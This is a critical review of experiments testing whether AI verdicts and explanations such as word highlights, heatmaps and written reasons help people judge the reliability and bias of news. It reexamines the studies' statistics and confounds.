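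Some readers may still benefit more than others. The experiment had enough people to detect an average gain of about a point, but it could detect differences between small groups only if they were much larger.

Horne and colleagues also state that the assistant significantly helped every group except people who often share news. But the tests they cite compare the three conditions averaged over all the groups, so they don't show that each group improved. People who never read the news gave reliable articles an average of 6.4 without help and 5.6 with the verdict, so their ratings got worse. That may also be chance, because few people in such a sample are likely to say they never read the news.

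Participants' politics made little difference to their ratings. Very liberal participants rated reliable articles as more reliable than other participants did, but there was no comparable difference for the other article types. Conservatives who saw the explanation as well as the verdict rated biased articles as less biased than conservatives who saw only the verdict (6.91 versus 7.95 for left-leaning articles, and 6.54 versus 7.37 for right-leaning ones). Each condition had fewer than 50 conservatives, so these averages are very uncertain.

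### A larger test of who responds to advice

*Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (Horne, 2024) tested differences in benefit with a larger sample. It recruited 2,215 American users of Facebook or Twitter, of whom 2,049 completed the study. Each participant saw eight social media posts, four of them false. Depending on the participant's group, the false posts carried no warning or a warning from the platform, other users, fact-checkers or an AI tool. The warnings had no highlights or explanations, so the experiment tested how people respond to a verdict alone.

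All four kinds of warning lowered trust in false posts. Liberals trusted false posts less than conservatives did at baseline. The platform's warning also seemed to help liberals more, lowering their trust by 0.46 standard deviations compared with 0.19 for conservatives. But when Horne tested the interaction directly, it was far from significant (p = 0.73). The subgroup results are therefore not reliable evidence that one group benefited more, even though the study had three times as many participants as the 2019 experiment.

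The result for trust in news organisations was firmer. People with low trust responded significantly less to warnings from the platform, other users and fact-checkers. Trust made no detectable difference to how people responded to the AI warning (p = 0.78), which was the most effective of the four among people with low trust. Because the assistant in the 2019 experiment also presented itself as an AI system, this later result gives little reason to expect the two interactions with trust in mainstream media to recur. However, the experiments used different questions to measure trust, and only the earlier one included explanations.

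### Why the gain on unreliable articles may not carry over

The evidence that the 2019 explanations improved ratings on average is much stronger than the evidence that they helped some readers more than others, but the experiment favoured the assistant in several ways.

Most importantly, the assistant's verdict matched the raters' label on every article, and it never gave an uncertain probability near 50%. Anyone who moved their rating towards its verdict would therefore improve, whether or not they understood the explanation. Some participants admitted doing this, including one who wrote, "I based it on the AI system since I know nothing about this." The explanation may have helped people notice signs of unreliable writing, or it may have made them more willing to accept the percentage in red. The second effect is possible, because Lai and Tan's random highlights contained no useful information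 but still raised the follow rate for hotel reviews. Horne and colleagues had no comparable control group.

An assistant whose correct verdicts persuade people could also mislead them when it is wrong. In three experiments with 1,313 people in total, Horne and Nevo (2025) found that participants relied on misplaced warning labels when deciding which headlines to trust (*People adhere to content warning labels even when they are wrong*).

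The articles were also unusually clear-cut. The researchers kept only those on which all five raters agreed, which removed the borderline cases where a reader might most want advice. Four of the raters were study authors. The fifth was an outside communications expert, whose agreement makes it less likely that the labels reflect the team's quirks, but all five used the team's checklist.

That checklist creates a further problem because it overlaps with the explanation. These were the criteria:

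| Unreliable | Biased |
|---|---|
| Misleading title | One-sided title |
| No supporting evidence | Reports only one side |
| Logical fallacies | Subjective statements or opinion |
| Overly emotional tone | Overly emotional tone |
| Factual errors | A call to action |
| References to unreliable sources | |

An article counted as unreliable if the raters marked several of the criteria, even if it contained no factual errors. Emotional tone was a criterion for both unreliability and bias, and subjectivity was a criterion for bias. The random forests used similar features, and the explanation screen named features and highlighted examples of them. Participants received no definition of reliability or bias, but those who saw the explanation could learn from it part of what the researchers meant by "unreliable".

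Suppose an article is accurate but angrily written. A reader who thinks the facts are right might rate it 7 without help, but 4 if the explanation highlighted the angry phrases. If the raters had marked the article as unreliable, partly for its tone, the lower rating would count as an improvement, even though the reader had learned nothing about whether the claims were true. We can't tell from the published results how often this happened. The comparison would have been fairer if the text-only group had used the same checklist.

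The highlights can still be useful despite the overlap, because emotional and one-sided writing can be a fair warning sign. Some participants already relied on style without help, mentioning an aggressive tone or a lack of evidence in their comments. But in this experiment, the evidence that highlights bring readers closer to a particular standard of good journalism is stronger than the evidence that they help readers tell true claims from false ones.

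Classifiers of this type may also be less accurate on new material. Przybyła (2020), in *Capturing the Style of Fake News*, showed that general-purpose text classifiers can seem accurate but overfit to their training data, learning to recognise particular publishers and doing worse on others. To test for this, Przybyła collected 103,219 documents from 223 sources that media experts had labelled. Horne and colleagues only needed an assistant that was accurate on their own small set of articles, and they left open how well it would do on others.

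Participants had to read each article and answer a comprehension question about it. Horne and colleagues point out that many people on social media skim articles or read only the headline. Such readers may never reach the highlights. Participants also couldn't see which outlet had published an article, so its wording mattered more than it normally would. In everyday reading, people might judge an article by a name like "Infowars" or "Associated Press" before they see any highlights.

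### Explanations in a web browser

Przybyła and Soto (2021), in *When classification accuracy is not enough*, came closer to everyday reading by building a browser extension that rates the credibility of news stories as people browse. Its two classifiers are a linear model that uses stylometric features (measurable properties of writing style) and a recurrent neural network, which processes a text in order. Interactive displays let readers explore the reasons for a score instead of looking at fixed highlights.

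In two user studies, people judged credibility significantly more accurately and more confidently after using the extension. The neural network classified test data more accurately than the stylometric classifier, but participants seemed to find the stylometric one easier to interpret. Lai and colleagues had found something similar with hotel reviews, where readers did better with highlights from a simple linear model than with those from the more accurate BERT.

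The extension supplies both a score and an explanation, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show how much the explanation helped beyond the score. In the 2019 experiment, for example, the verdict alone accounted for the entire gain on reliable articles. Higher confidence isn't necessarily a benefit, since people would also be surer of their ratings when the score had misled them.

The extension has not found a wide audience. Its page in the store for Google's browser, Chrome Web Store's *Credibilator*, lists 27 users.

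### Marking biased phrases

If highlights teach people to recognize biased writing, the benefit should last after the highlights are removed. *Enhancing Media Literacy* (Spinde, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested this in two experiments. The highlights marked text that human annotators or a classifier had judged biased. They didn't show which words had influenced a model, so they weren't token-level rationales.

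Spinde and colleagues asked 470 people to rate 23 sentences from news articles for bias, then another 23 without highlights. For the first 23, one group saw yellow highlights on the sentences that human experts had labelled as biased, a second group saw them on the sentences that a neural language model had labelled as biased, and a control group saw none. The researchers scored all participants by how well their answers matched the experts' labels.

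They report that both kinds of highlight improved people's ability to detect bias. But that comparison averages the two halves, and in the first half the answers were partly on the screen. The unmarked sentences are a better test of learning. On those, people who had seen the experts' labels did significantly better than the control group, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The advantage for people who had seen the model's labels was nearly as large but not statistically significant (p = 0.077). The control group also improved between the two halves, so some of the learning came from practice at thinking about bias.

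A second experiment, with 846 people, used whole articles. During training, participants compared two articles about the trial of Kyle Rittenhouse, who had shot three people during a protest in 2020. Some saw biased phrases underlined, some saw biased sentences shaded in grey, some saw both, and some saw neither. Afterwards, everyone read an unmarked article about the launch of the James Webb Space Telescope and marked the bias themselves.

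People who had seen underlined phrases were significantly better at finding biased sentences in the new article. Shaded sentences also helped, but only people who hadn't seen underlined phrases. Readers therefore seem to learn more from precise marks than from broad ones, perhaps because they still have to work out what is wrong with a shaded sentence. The gains were modest, at most 0.08 on the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1.

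The marks helped less with judging whole articles. During training, participants chose which of two articles was more biased, and neither underlining biased phrases nor shading sentences significantly improved their choices, even with the marks visible. Only marking politicised phrases (wording typical of left-wing or right-wing outlets) helped, raising the share of correct choices from 62.7% to 70.8%, but people who had trained with these marks were slightly worse at finding biased sentences later. Finding biased phrases and rating an article are evidently different skills. Horne and colleagues measured only ratings, so their experiment can't show whether people learned to find anything for themselves.

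Spinde and colleagues also found that more conservative participants were less accurate overall and gained less from shaded sentences (p = 0.005). They found no such difference in benefit for underlined phrases. Their analysis covered about two dozen effects of the participants' and articles' politics, so the result for shaded sentences is suggestive but could be due to chance. In the experiment with single sentences, political views did not significantly affect how much participants benefited from training.

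### Tailored advice

Horne and colleagues ended their 2019 paper by suggesting that assistants should adapt to the reader. For example, heavy social media users might respond better to their friends' opinions, while active news readers might get more from highlighted features. Most of the same team followed this up with an experiment, described in *Tailoring heuristics and timing AI interventions for supporting news veracity assessments* (Horne, Nevo and colleagues, 2021). Nearly 800 people took part, according to Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *When a Story is Breaking, AI Can Help Consumers Identify Fake News* (2021).

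The researchers first asked people why they believed or doubted articles, then wrote advice that matched two common kinds of reason. They didn't tailor the advice to individual readers, despite the paper's title. Advice about the source described the outlet as trusted or not trusted by the AI system. Advice about the content described the article as rated accurate and reliable, or inaccurate and unreliable. Generic advice described the system only as believing or not believing the article. None of the advice included highlights or evidence.

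Some participants read about climate change or vaccination, and others about COVID-19, which was a new subject at the time. The table shows how many correctly judged whether the article was true or false.

| Advice | Climate change and vaccination | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 72% |
| Generic | 82% | 84% |
| About the source | 83% | 93% |
| About the content | 84% | 93% |

The advice made no difference on familiar subjects. On COVID-19, generic advice raised accuracy by 12 points and more specific advice raised it by 21. The nine-point difference between them is less certain. The researchers report it as significant at p = 0.04, but they used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the expected direction. A standard two-sided test would give a p value of about 0.07 to 0.08.

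The researchers' explanation is that people ignore advice when they already have firm beliefs about a subject. Their count of readers' reasons gives this only limited support, because about 29% of people reading about familiar subjects said that an article agreed or conflicted with their beliefs, compared with 30% for COVID-19. The researchers rely more on the comments themselves, which were more elaborate and more certain when people wrote about climate change. The two sets of articles also differed in more than novelty, since participants read the COVID-19 ones early in the pandemic, when reliable information was scarce and the stakes were high.

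If the explanation is right, the same reader may benefit from advice on some subjects but not others. For example, a reader could ignore an assistant on climate change but follow it closely on a new disease. Habits such as sharing news on social media would then poorly predict who needs help, and researchers would have to ask participants what they already believed about each article's subject. In 2019, Horne and colleagues asked about general familiarity with politics, but not about the subjects of the articles.

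## Do word heatmaps improve judgements of headlines beyond the model's verdict?

A headline gives readers much less information than a hotel review or a full article. The headlines that Mohseni and colleagues used to train their fake news detector averaged 15 words, so a heatmap has few words to highlight. Wording alone also can't confirm that an event took place.

Two experiments showed people a model's verdict on headlines, with or without a display of influential words. Mohseni and colleagues found that people who saw a heatmap relied less on a detector that was usually right. Lim and Perrault found that one style of display slightly improved people's answers, but the fact-checker in their study apparently never made a mistake. Neither result shows that highlighted words help readers tell true headlines from false ones.

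### Choosing true stories to share

Mohseni and colleagues recruited 220 crowdworkers and kept 201 after removing people who finished in under ten minutes or barely used the interface. Each participant went through a queue of headlines from the fact-checking site Snopes, half true and half fake, with a list of related articles under each one. The instructions asked participants to share 12 true stories, and they could also report a story as fake or skip it. Sharing therefore tested their judgement rather than their social media habits.

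There were five groups:

- The unaided group saw the headlines and related articles.
- The verdict-only group could also see the detector's verdict and its confidence.
- The heatmap group could see the verdict and a heatmap of the words in the headline and related articles, shaded by attention weight.
- The chart group could see the verdict, charts of how much each article and its source had contributed, and the three most important sentences in each article.
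- The last group could see all of these explanations.

The verdict and explanations stayed hidden until a participant clicked to open them. The detector averaged the outputs of four classifiers and was 73.65% accurate on test stories. In the experiment, the researchers arranged the queue so that one verdict in four was wrong for every participant. Participants didn't know this, and nobody told them whether their answers were right.

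In the main comparison, which involved three of the groups, an average of 68.4% of the stories that unaided participants shared were true, compared with 75.05% for participants with all the explanations. This difference was borderline significant (p = 0.050). The evidence was a little stronger for reported stories. In the group with all the explanations, 73.8% of reported stories were fake, a significantly higher share than in the unaided group (p = 0.019).

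Neither comparison isolates the effect of the explanations, because the unaided group had no verdict. Adding explanations to the verdict brought no significant improvement. The 2020 preprint doesn't give the verdict-only group's average, but places it between the other two. With about 37 people in each group, the margin of error for a difference between groups is roughly 5 points, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three points.

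The 75.05% is less impressive than it looks. Half the stories were true, and the detector made mistakes equally often on true and fake ones. If someone shared only stories that the detector called true, the expected proportion of true stories would be:

(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.75

People with every available explanation therefore did about as well as they would have by always accepting the detector's verdict. Since they could also use their own judgement, they should have done better than 75% if the explanations had helped them notice when the detector was wrong.

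This comparison didn't include the heatmap group, so the experiment doesn't show whether a heatmap alone affects how well people choose true stories.

The final version of the paper appeared in 2021. Seo, Lee and colleagues (2024) cite that version in *Reliability Matters* and give the same summary of its result, that the extra explanations did not reduce belief in misinformation.

### Less reliance on the detector

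The heatmap did affect how people treated the detector. The table compares the four groups that had a verdict. "Correct guesses" is the share of the detector's verdicts that participants predicted correctly.

| Available to readers | Agreement rate | Estimate of the detector's accuracy | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | about 0.70 | 53.05% | between the extremes |
| Verdict and heatmap | 0.51 | 45.55% | 54.65% (lowest) |
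| Verdict and charts | about 0.70 | 58.70% | between the extremes |
| Verdict and all explanations | about 0.70 | 50.38% | 62.20% (highest) |

The heatmap group agreed with the detector significantly less than every other group did (p < 0.001 in each case). It also gave a significantly lower estimate of the detector's accuracy than the chart group did, but not a significantly lower one than the group that saw only the verdict. Its guesses were significantly worse than those of the group with all the explanations, but not significantly worse than those of the verdict-only group.

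The heatmap group did barely better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time because the detector could give only two answers. Arora and colleagues also found that highlights did not help people predict a classifier's output for hotel reviews.

Highlights may make people worse at predicting a model's verdict. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) tested how well people could predict how detectors would classify a text, before and after seeing explanations. People who saw LIME explanations did 13.12% worse afterwards (p = 0.006). Yet users rated LIME as more useful than SHAP and a third method, neither of which made predictions worse.

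### Is lower trust better trust?

Mohseni and colleagues see the heatmap group's lower trust as a success. They think participants had expected a more sophisticated detector and trusted it less once they discovered that it judged news by keywords. On this view, the heatmap helped them avoid overtrusting the detector.

Participants' comments give this some support. When asked how the detector worked, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned keywords, compared with 17.9% of people who saw only the verdict. A reader could reasonably be wary of a detector that judges news by its vocabulary, even if it has been right so far, because its accuracy might fall sharply on a new subject or once fake news writers learn which words to avoid.

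But the detector in the experiment was right three times out of four, more often than participants were without help. All four groups underestimated its accuracy. The heatmap group's average estimate, 45.55%, was below chance and the furthest from the true figure. If appropriate trust means trust that matches a system's accuracy, the heatmap group's trust was the least appropriate.

Lower agreement could still help if readers mainly rejected wrong verdicts. Suppose a reader opens 100 verdicts, 75 of them right, and agrees with 51. In the best case, the reader rejects all 25 wrong verdicts and 24 right ones, and gives 76 correct answers. In the worst case, the reader rejects only right verdicts and gives 26 correct answers. The preprint doesn't report agreement with right and wrong verdicts separately, so agreement of 0.51 is consistent with any result between these extremes.

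Other results in the same experiment make the best case unlikely. To choose which verdicts to reject, readers need some idea of when the detector will fail, and the heatmap group was the worst at predicting its verdicts. Across all the groups shown a verdict, people who predicted the detector better also agreed with it more (r = 0.280) and shared a higher proportion of true stories (r = 0.305). These correlations are modest, and attentive or well-informed participants may have done better at everything. Even so, if people who understood the detector had learned to distrust it, one would expect the opposite pattern.

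The heatmap may also have given people a false impression of how the detector worked. Three of its four classifiers used the related articles as well as the headline, and one also used the source. Readers who saw only shaded words could not tell that the source was used. In the heatmap group, 43.1% of people complained of limitations such as the detector having too little information or not covering several sides of a story, compared with an average of 19.3% in the other groups. Some people in the heatmap group may have been criticising the detector for leaving out evidence that it had used.

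The shaded words may not have been a good guide to the detector's reasoning. Mohseni and colleagues took them from attention weights, whose value as explanations is disputed, and removed very small scores to make the display clearer. The training data probably made the highlights harder to interpret too. The researchers gave every related article the same label as its headline, so an article that debunked a false rumour counted as fake. The detector could then have learned to treat words typical of careful debunking as signs of fake news. A reader who finds such highlights nonsensical has a reason to doubt the explanation, but it is harder to say what they imply about the verdict.

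A further difficulty is the way the researchers measured agreement. They counted the stories where a participant had opened the verdict and agreed with it, then divided by all the stories that the participant had shared or reported. In other words:

agreement rate = share of verdicts opened × share of opened verdicts that the reader agreed with

Someone who never opened the verdict would have an agreement rate of zero, even if all their answers matched it. People with all the explanations opened the verdict for about 95% of the stories they shared or reported, so their agreement rate of about 0.70 means they agreed with roughly 74% of the verdicts they saw. If the heatmap group agreed equally often but opened only 69% of the verdicts, its agreement rate would be 0.51, which matches the observed rate. The heatmap would then have made people less interested in the detector without making them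 more sceptical of its advice.

The heatmap group used the assistant significantly less than the group with all the explanations (p = 0.034), so clicking probably explains some of the gap in agreement, but it is unlikely to explain all of it. Across participants, the correlation between using the assistant and agreeing with it was only 0.228, and it should be strong if clicking were the main reason agreement differed. The low estimates of the detector's accuracy also point to some real loss of trust, since that question didn't depend on how often people clicked.

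The heatmap seems to have made people trust and consult the detector less, without helping them see when it was wrong. That is weaker than the claim that it prevented overtrust. The abstract's claim also became weaker between versions. According to the preprint, explanations helped participants to adjust their trust "accordingly for model limitations". In the published version, Mohseni and colleagues wrote that participants adjusted it "according to their perceptions of model limitations". The later wording fits the results better, because those perceptions can be wrong.

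### When explanations reduce trust in correct warnings

Seo and colleagues found that explanations reduced trust even though the warnings in their experiments were always right. Across three experiments, 2,692 crowdworkers rated the accuracy of 24 headlines about COVID-19. Half were fake, and each fake one carried a warning that an AI system disputed it. Some participants also saw a chart with three bars showing ratings for the content, the source and other users' comments. The charts didn't highlight any words.

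In all three experiments, people who saw only the warning trusted the system most. In the first, their trust averaged 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.23 for people who also saw the chart. Lower trust after an explanation therefore does not by itself show that readers have found a fault in the system.

The charts themselves may have been at fault. Seo and colleagues invented the scores, and they gave every fake headline a high credibility rating, 4 or 5 out of 5, on one of the three factors. A reader might see a warning that a story was false above a bar suggesting that its source was highly credible. That reader could reasonably trust the system less, even though the warning was correct and only the explanation was inconsistent with it.

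The second experiment added a version with red bars that measured how false each factor was. Average belief in the fake headlines was lower with these charts than with the warning alone (2.89 versus 3.17 out of 7). But the researchers reused the same numbers, so two of the three bars for each fake headline were near the "less false" end of the scale. Read literally, the charts partly contradicted the warning, so people may have responded more to the colour red and the word "false" than to the scores.

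They also became slightly more sceptical of real headlines. The gap between the average ratings of real and fake headlines was 2.31 points with the warning alone and 2.44 with the red charts, and the effect of the charts didn't differ significantly between real and fake news. The charts mainly made readers a little more doubtful of all headlines rather than better at telling real from fake.

### The same scores in different displays

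Lim and Perrault come closer to directly testing whether word displays add anything to a verdict on a headline. They asked 180 American crowdworkers to judge 12 political headlines, six true and six false, which Snopes had rated within the previous three months. The headlines looked like Facebook posts, and all appeared to come from the same neutral-sounding website. Every post was labelled with the automated fact-checker's verdict.

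The control group saw only this label. The other five groups also saw a report explaining the verdict. Three of these reports showed the influence of individual words in the styles of LIME, SHAP and attention. The other two quoted social media comments or excerpts from news articles. All the reports were mock-ups, and the three word displays used the same scores. Each group had 30 people.

Participants rated each headline as false, somewhat false, somewhat true or true. Lim and Perrault converted each rating to a score from 1 to 4, where 4 meant a definite answer that matched the headline's actual label.

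| Shown with the headline | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | 3.24 | 0.57 |
| Verdict and SHAP-style display | 3.49 | 0.44 |
| Verdict and attention-style display | 3.21 | 0.53 |
| Verdict and news excerpts | 3.31 | 0.41 |

Only the SHAP style did significantly better than the verdict alone. It also did better than the attention style, although both displayed the same scores. Lim and Perrault suggest that the SHAP style was more convincing because its highlights, unlike those in the attention style, were signed. In the hotel review experiments, signed highlights probably helped by revealing the model's verdict. Here the verdict was already on the screen, so they can't have helped in that way. More likely, a row of colours matching the verdict made it more persuasive.

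People who saw the attention style also scored significantly lower on true headlines than on false ones (p = 0.01). Perhaps they saw dark shading as a warning and took the most influential words in a true headline as signs that something was wrong.

The advantage of the SHAP style is small and may be less certain than the reported significance suggests. Lim and Perrault compared the six groups with a Kruskal-Wallis test, which ranks all the scores and checks whether some groups rank higher than others. A standard formula for the size of the effect is:

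effect size = (H − k + 1) / (n − k)

Here H is the test statistic (14.58), k is the number of groups (6) and n is the number of scores. The reported effect size is 0.027, so the displays accounted for about 3% of the variation. The formula gives 0.027 if n is 360, but 0.055 if n is 180. The effect size reported for sharing also matches 360 scores. Each person therefore seems to have contributed two scores, one for true headlines and one for false ones, although the test assumes independent scores. People who trust the fact-checker probably score well on both kinds of headline, and if so, the test overstates the evidence.

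A higher score also doesn't necessarily mean that people judged more headlines correctly. The SHAP style's advantage was 0.25 points. The average would rise by that much if a quarter of the answers changed from "somewhat true" to "true" on true headlines, or from "somewhat false" to "false" on false ones, even though nobody had changed their mind about whether a headline was true.

### What follows if the fact-checker is always right

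Lim and Perrault measure agreement with the fact-checker by comparing answers with the true labels, which works only if every verdict was correct. They don't explicitly say that the verdicts were all correct, but their scoring makes sense only if they were.

The experiment therefore can't show whether people judged the headlines well or just followed the label. Anything that made them more willing to follow the label would have raised their scores, even if it contained no useful information.

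The same problem affects the other main finding, that answers varied less with the LIME and SHAP styles than with the verdict alone. Lim and Perrault say this shows that people relied on the explanations, and they call it a clear benefit because the explanations reinforced people's judgements. They cite Lai and Tan's finding that even irrelevant details can increase trust in a model, but that finding is better read as a warning. A display that draws people towards the same answer does harm when that answer is wrong, and this experiment only included cases where it was right.

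The narrower spread is also hard to interpret. No score could exceed 4, so scores had less room to vary as the average approached that limit. The news excerpts produced a slightly smaller standard deviation than the SHAP style, but their spread did not differ significantly from the control group's. Lim and Perrault suggest that the explanations made people more confident, but they didn't ask about confidence, and people can give similar answers without being sure of them.

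None of the displays significantly changed people's willingness to share the headlines on social media. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average was 2.28 with the verdict alone, 2.08 with the LIME style, 2.04 with SHAP and 2.29 with attention (p = 0.36 across all six groups). With 30 people in each group, the margin of error on these differences is about half a point, so a small effect is possible. A lower average isn't necessarily better, because the aim is to reduce sharing of false headlines but not of true ones. The displays' effects on sharing didn't differ significantly between true and false headlines.

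Of the 133 participants who gave a usable opinion of the reports, 69 were positive overall and 36 were negative. But 23 people called the fact-checker untrustworthy, and only seven called it trustworthy. Nine thought it was inaccurate, even though its verdicts were apparently always right.

Two people worried that anyone who learned how the fact-checking model weighted words could write posts to get around it. In response, Lim and Perrault suggest it may be better to keep word-level explanations for developers and professional fact-checkers, and show the public written reasons or examples instead.

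### Smaller and newer studies

Rai's bachelor's thesis at Radboud University, *Using Back-Propagation based Highlights as an Explanation in Human Fake News Detection*, tested highlights that trace a neural network's output back to the words that contributed to it. People who saw explanations were more accurate on average than those who didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. The thesis is under a permanent embargo, and its public summary doesn't give the group sizes or say whether the comparison group saw the model's verdict. It adds little to the larger experiments.

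In *User Perceptions of Automatic Fake News Detection*, Tafur and Sarkar (2023) tested a verdict without any highlights. They showed 40 crowdworkers 40 short articles, each with a headline and one paragraph. Half of the articles came with a verdict from an imaginary algorithm that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was 60.5% without the verdict and 68.0% with it, a gain of 7.5 points. In Mohseni and colleagues' experiment, the verdict and all the explanations together produced a gain of 6.65 points, with a slightly more accurate detector. The tasks differed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a verdict can evidently produce a gain of that size without any explanation.

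Tafur and Sarkar's participants agreed with the algorithm 72.5% of the time overall and 57.8% of the time when it was wrong. The overall rate is close to the roughly 70% in most of Mohseni and colleagues' groups. Overtrust is therefore a problem with verdicts on news, and a display that reduced agreement only when the algorithm was wrong would be valuable.

Researchers are still testing word highlights on misinformation. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, Yao (2026) presents SHAP scores for individual words in an online judgement task with five versions of the interface. One version has no AI, a comparison that Lim and Perrault didn't include.

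Hinterreiter and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Indicators to Increase the Detection of Linguistic Media Bias*, tested whether highlighting biased words in short news texts helps people find such words later in unmarked texts. They had 214 Americans read nine statements of 40 to 70 words about Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter. One group saw grey highlights on words that three researchers had marked as biased. Five groups saw other indicators, such as a gauge of how biased the statement was, and a control group saw none. Everyone then read six unmarked statements about abortion and clicked on the words they considered biased.

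People who had seen the highlights found 37% of the biased words, compared with 25% in the control group, and wrongly flagged proportionally fewer words. After adjustment for differences such as age and politics, their F1 score was 0.067 higher than the control group's (p = 0.040). The gauge, which didn't mark any words, raised the F1 score by the same amount. On a second measure, which separates skill at recognising biased words from a general readiness to click, only the highlights significantly improved performance. Because six indicators were compared with the control group, neither result for the highlights would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. The results are consistent with Spinde and colleagues' finding that marking biased phrases can help people find others later.

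The benefit didn't extend to what people said they would share. On a scale from −3 to 3, average willingness was −1.63 with the highlights and −1.67 in the control group. Politics also affected detection more than any of the indicators did, and people were worse at finding biased words in statements that matched their own views.

Like the marks in Spinde and colleagues' experiments, these highlights weren't token-level rationales. A reader can learn why "Team Blue made a risky bet" is a slanted description of the Democrats' campaign on abortion rights, and then recognise similar language elsewhere. But a headline can be false without slanted wording. One of the false headlines in Lim and Perrault's experiment stated that the former UN ambassador Nikki Haley had changed her name to be "Less Foreign-Sounding". To check this, a reader needs to know something about Haley's name, which shading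 the headline's words doesn't provide.

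## Do lay readers gain more from explanations than journalists do?

Journalists are more likely than most people to know the background to a news story or how to check it, so they may need an AI system's explanations less. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, compared journalists with lay readers and concluded that written explanations bring lay readers close to expert level. Lay readers did gain more from the system as a whole, but the results don't show that the explanations were the reason.

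### An experiment with ideal explanations

Schmitt and colleagues recruited 406 crowdworkers, along with 27 journalists from media outlets that work with their institute. Everyone judged eight news items about the environment, crime or gender, taken from Snopes and a similar site, PolitiFact. They rated how true each item was from 0 to 100%, then saw the system's rating and could revise their own.

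The AI system was simulated. The researchers chose its ratings in advance, making six right and two wrong. Each participant used one of three versions:

- The verdict-only version showed the item, its source, its publication date and the system's rating.
- The highlights version added a readability label (easy, medium or hard) and two colours of highlight, yellow for passages that bore on the item's truth and cyan for emotional language.
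- The free-text version added a short written reason for the rating, without highlights.

The researchers marked the highlights by hand and based the written reasons on work by human fact-checkers. There was no model whose reasoning the highlights could reflect, so they weren't token-level rationales. The experiment therefore tests an ideal display, not the output of a method such as LIME or SHAP. It also can't separate the effect of the highlights from that of the readability label.

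### Gains from the whole system

| Participants | Accuracy before seeing the system | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |

The crowdworkers' gain was statistically significant, but the journalists' was not (p = 0.72). Crowdworkers with help also did better than the system. They averaged about 6.6 correct answers out of eight, while the system got six right (75%), so they must have rejected some of its wrong verdicts.

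These figures combine all three versions. The nine-point gain includes the effect of the verdict, the effect of the explanations for those who saw them, and any benefit from thinking about an item twice. No group rated the items again without help, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from each.

The journalists also had little to gain from this system, because they were more accurate than it was. A system that was right 95% of the time might have helped them too. Their lack of improvement is therefore weak evidence that experts don't benefit from explanations.

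### Did free text bring lay readers level with experts?

Schmitt and colleagues base their conclusion about free text on the gap between crowdworkers and journalists in each version. Journalists were significantly more accurate with highlights (p = 0.02) but not with free text (p = 0.32). However, a non-significant difference doesn't show that two groups are equally accurate, especially when one of them has only about ten people. The gap was also non-significant with the verdict alone (p = 0.06), so the same reasoning would imply that crowdworkers matched journalists without any explanation.

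The size of each gap is more informative than its p value. Schmitt and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test, which compares every crowdworker with every journalist and produces a statistic called U. From U, we can estimate the chance that a randomly chosen journalist was more accurate than a randomly chosen crowdworker, with ties counting as half:

chance = 1 − U / (number of crowdworkers × number of journalists)

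A result of 50% would mean no difference. The calculation depends on the number of journalists in each version, which is uncertain because the main text gives 8, 9 and 10 while the table of participants gives 10, 7 and 10. The estimates below use 7, 10 and 10 because those numbers reproduce the reported p values and the other two sets do not.

| Version | Reported p value | Estimated chance that the journalist was more accurate |
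|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 0.06 | 71% |
| Highlights | 0.02 | 71% |
| Free text | 0.32 | 59% |

On these estimates, the gap was as large with highlights as with the verdict alone. Only the highlights result was statistically significant, because that version had more journalists. The gap looks smaller with free text, but each estimate has a margin of error of about 20 points, so the true gap may have been the same in all three versions. The numbers in the main text would give 74%, 67% and 59%, which are just as uncertain.

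A smaller gap could also mean that the ten journalists who saw free text happened to be less accurate than the others. A better test would compare crowdworkers who saw free text with crowdworkers who saw only the verdict. With more than 130 people in each group, it could probably have detected a difference of about five points. Schmitt and colleagues made this comparison for trust, understandability and usefulness, but they don't report it for accuracy in the main text or the appendices.

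### A second account of the same data

A year later, Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Beyond Transparency* that explanations "do not consistently improve human-AI performance". The paper appears to use the same data as the first, although its conclusion seems to contradict the earlier one. Both papers start with 600 participants and exclude 167, and several of their test statistics are identical. The Berlin research institute BIFOLD, in *Effective transparency is inevitable for AI in intelligent decision support* (2025), says that the later work incorporates the earlier study of crowdworkers and journalists. A third paper, *Evaluating Human-Centered AI Explanations*, also reports 406 crowdworkers and 27 journalists. The three publications should therefore count as one experiment.

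The 2025 paper plots accuracy for each version but doesn't test the differences. With free text, both crowdworkers and journalists had higher median accuracy, but their scores varied more. Schmitt and colleagues suggest that written reasons leave more room for individual interpretation. The typical reader may have done better with them while others did worse. The plot allows only a rough comparison, though, because each person judged just eight items, so one more correct answer raises a score by 12.5 points.

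The two conclusions are compatible because they concern different comparisons. In 2024, the researchers emphasised that crowdworkers with free text were not significantly less accurate than journalists. In 2025, they emphasised that accuracy did not rise reliably from one version to the next. The more cautious 2025 conclusion fits the evidence better, because neither paper shows that free text made lay readers more accurate than the verdict alone did.

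Many participants wanted explanations. In their comments, 20.3% of those who saw only the verdict asked how the system had reached its ratings, compared with 10.0% of those with highlights and 8.3% of those with free text. But when asked how they usually judge news, about 69% of participants mentioned the source's reputation, and they most often requested information about the source. Warren and Shklovski (2026) similarly found in *Show me the evidence* that non-experts consistently used the underlying evidence to check an AI system's claims.

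### Trust and the two wrong verdicts

Both kinds of explanation significantly increased crowdworkers' trust in the system, even though its verdicts were the same in every version. Crowdworkers trusted the system more than journalists did when they saw the verdict alone or with highlights, but the difference was not significant with free text. Journalists' trust after each item didn't differ significantly between versions. In the final survey, however, journalists who had seen either kind of explanation reported significantly more trust than those who had seen none.

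Participants' usefulness ratings are hard to interpret. After each item, everyone rated how useful the "explainability features" were, including people whose version had none. Crowdworkers in that group gave significantly higher ratings than journalists. These crowdworkers may have been rating the whole screen, or tending to agree with positive statements.

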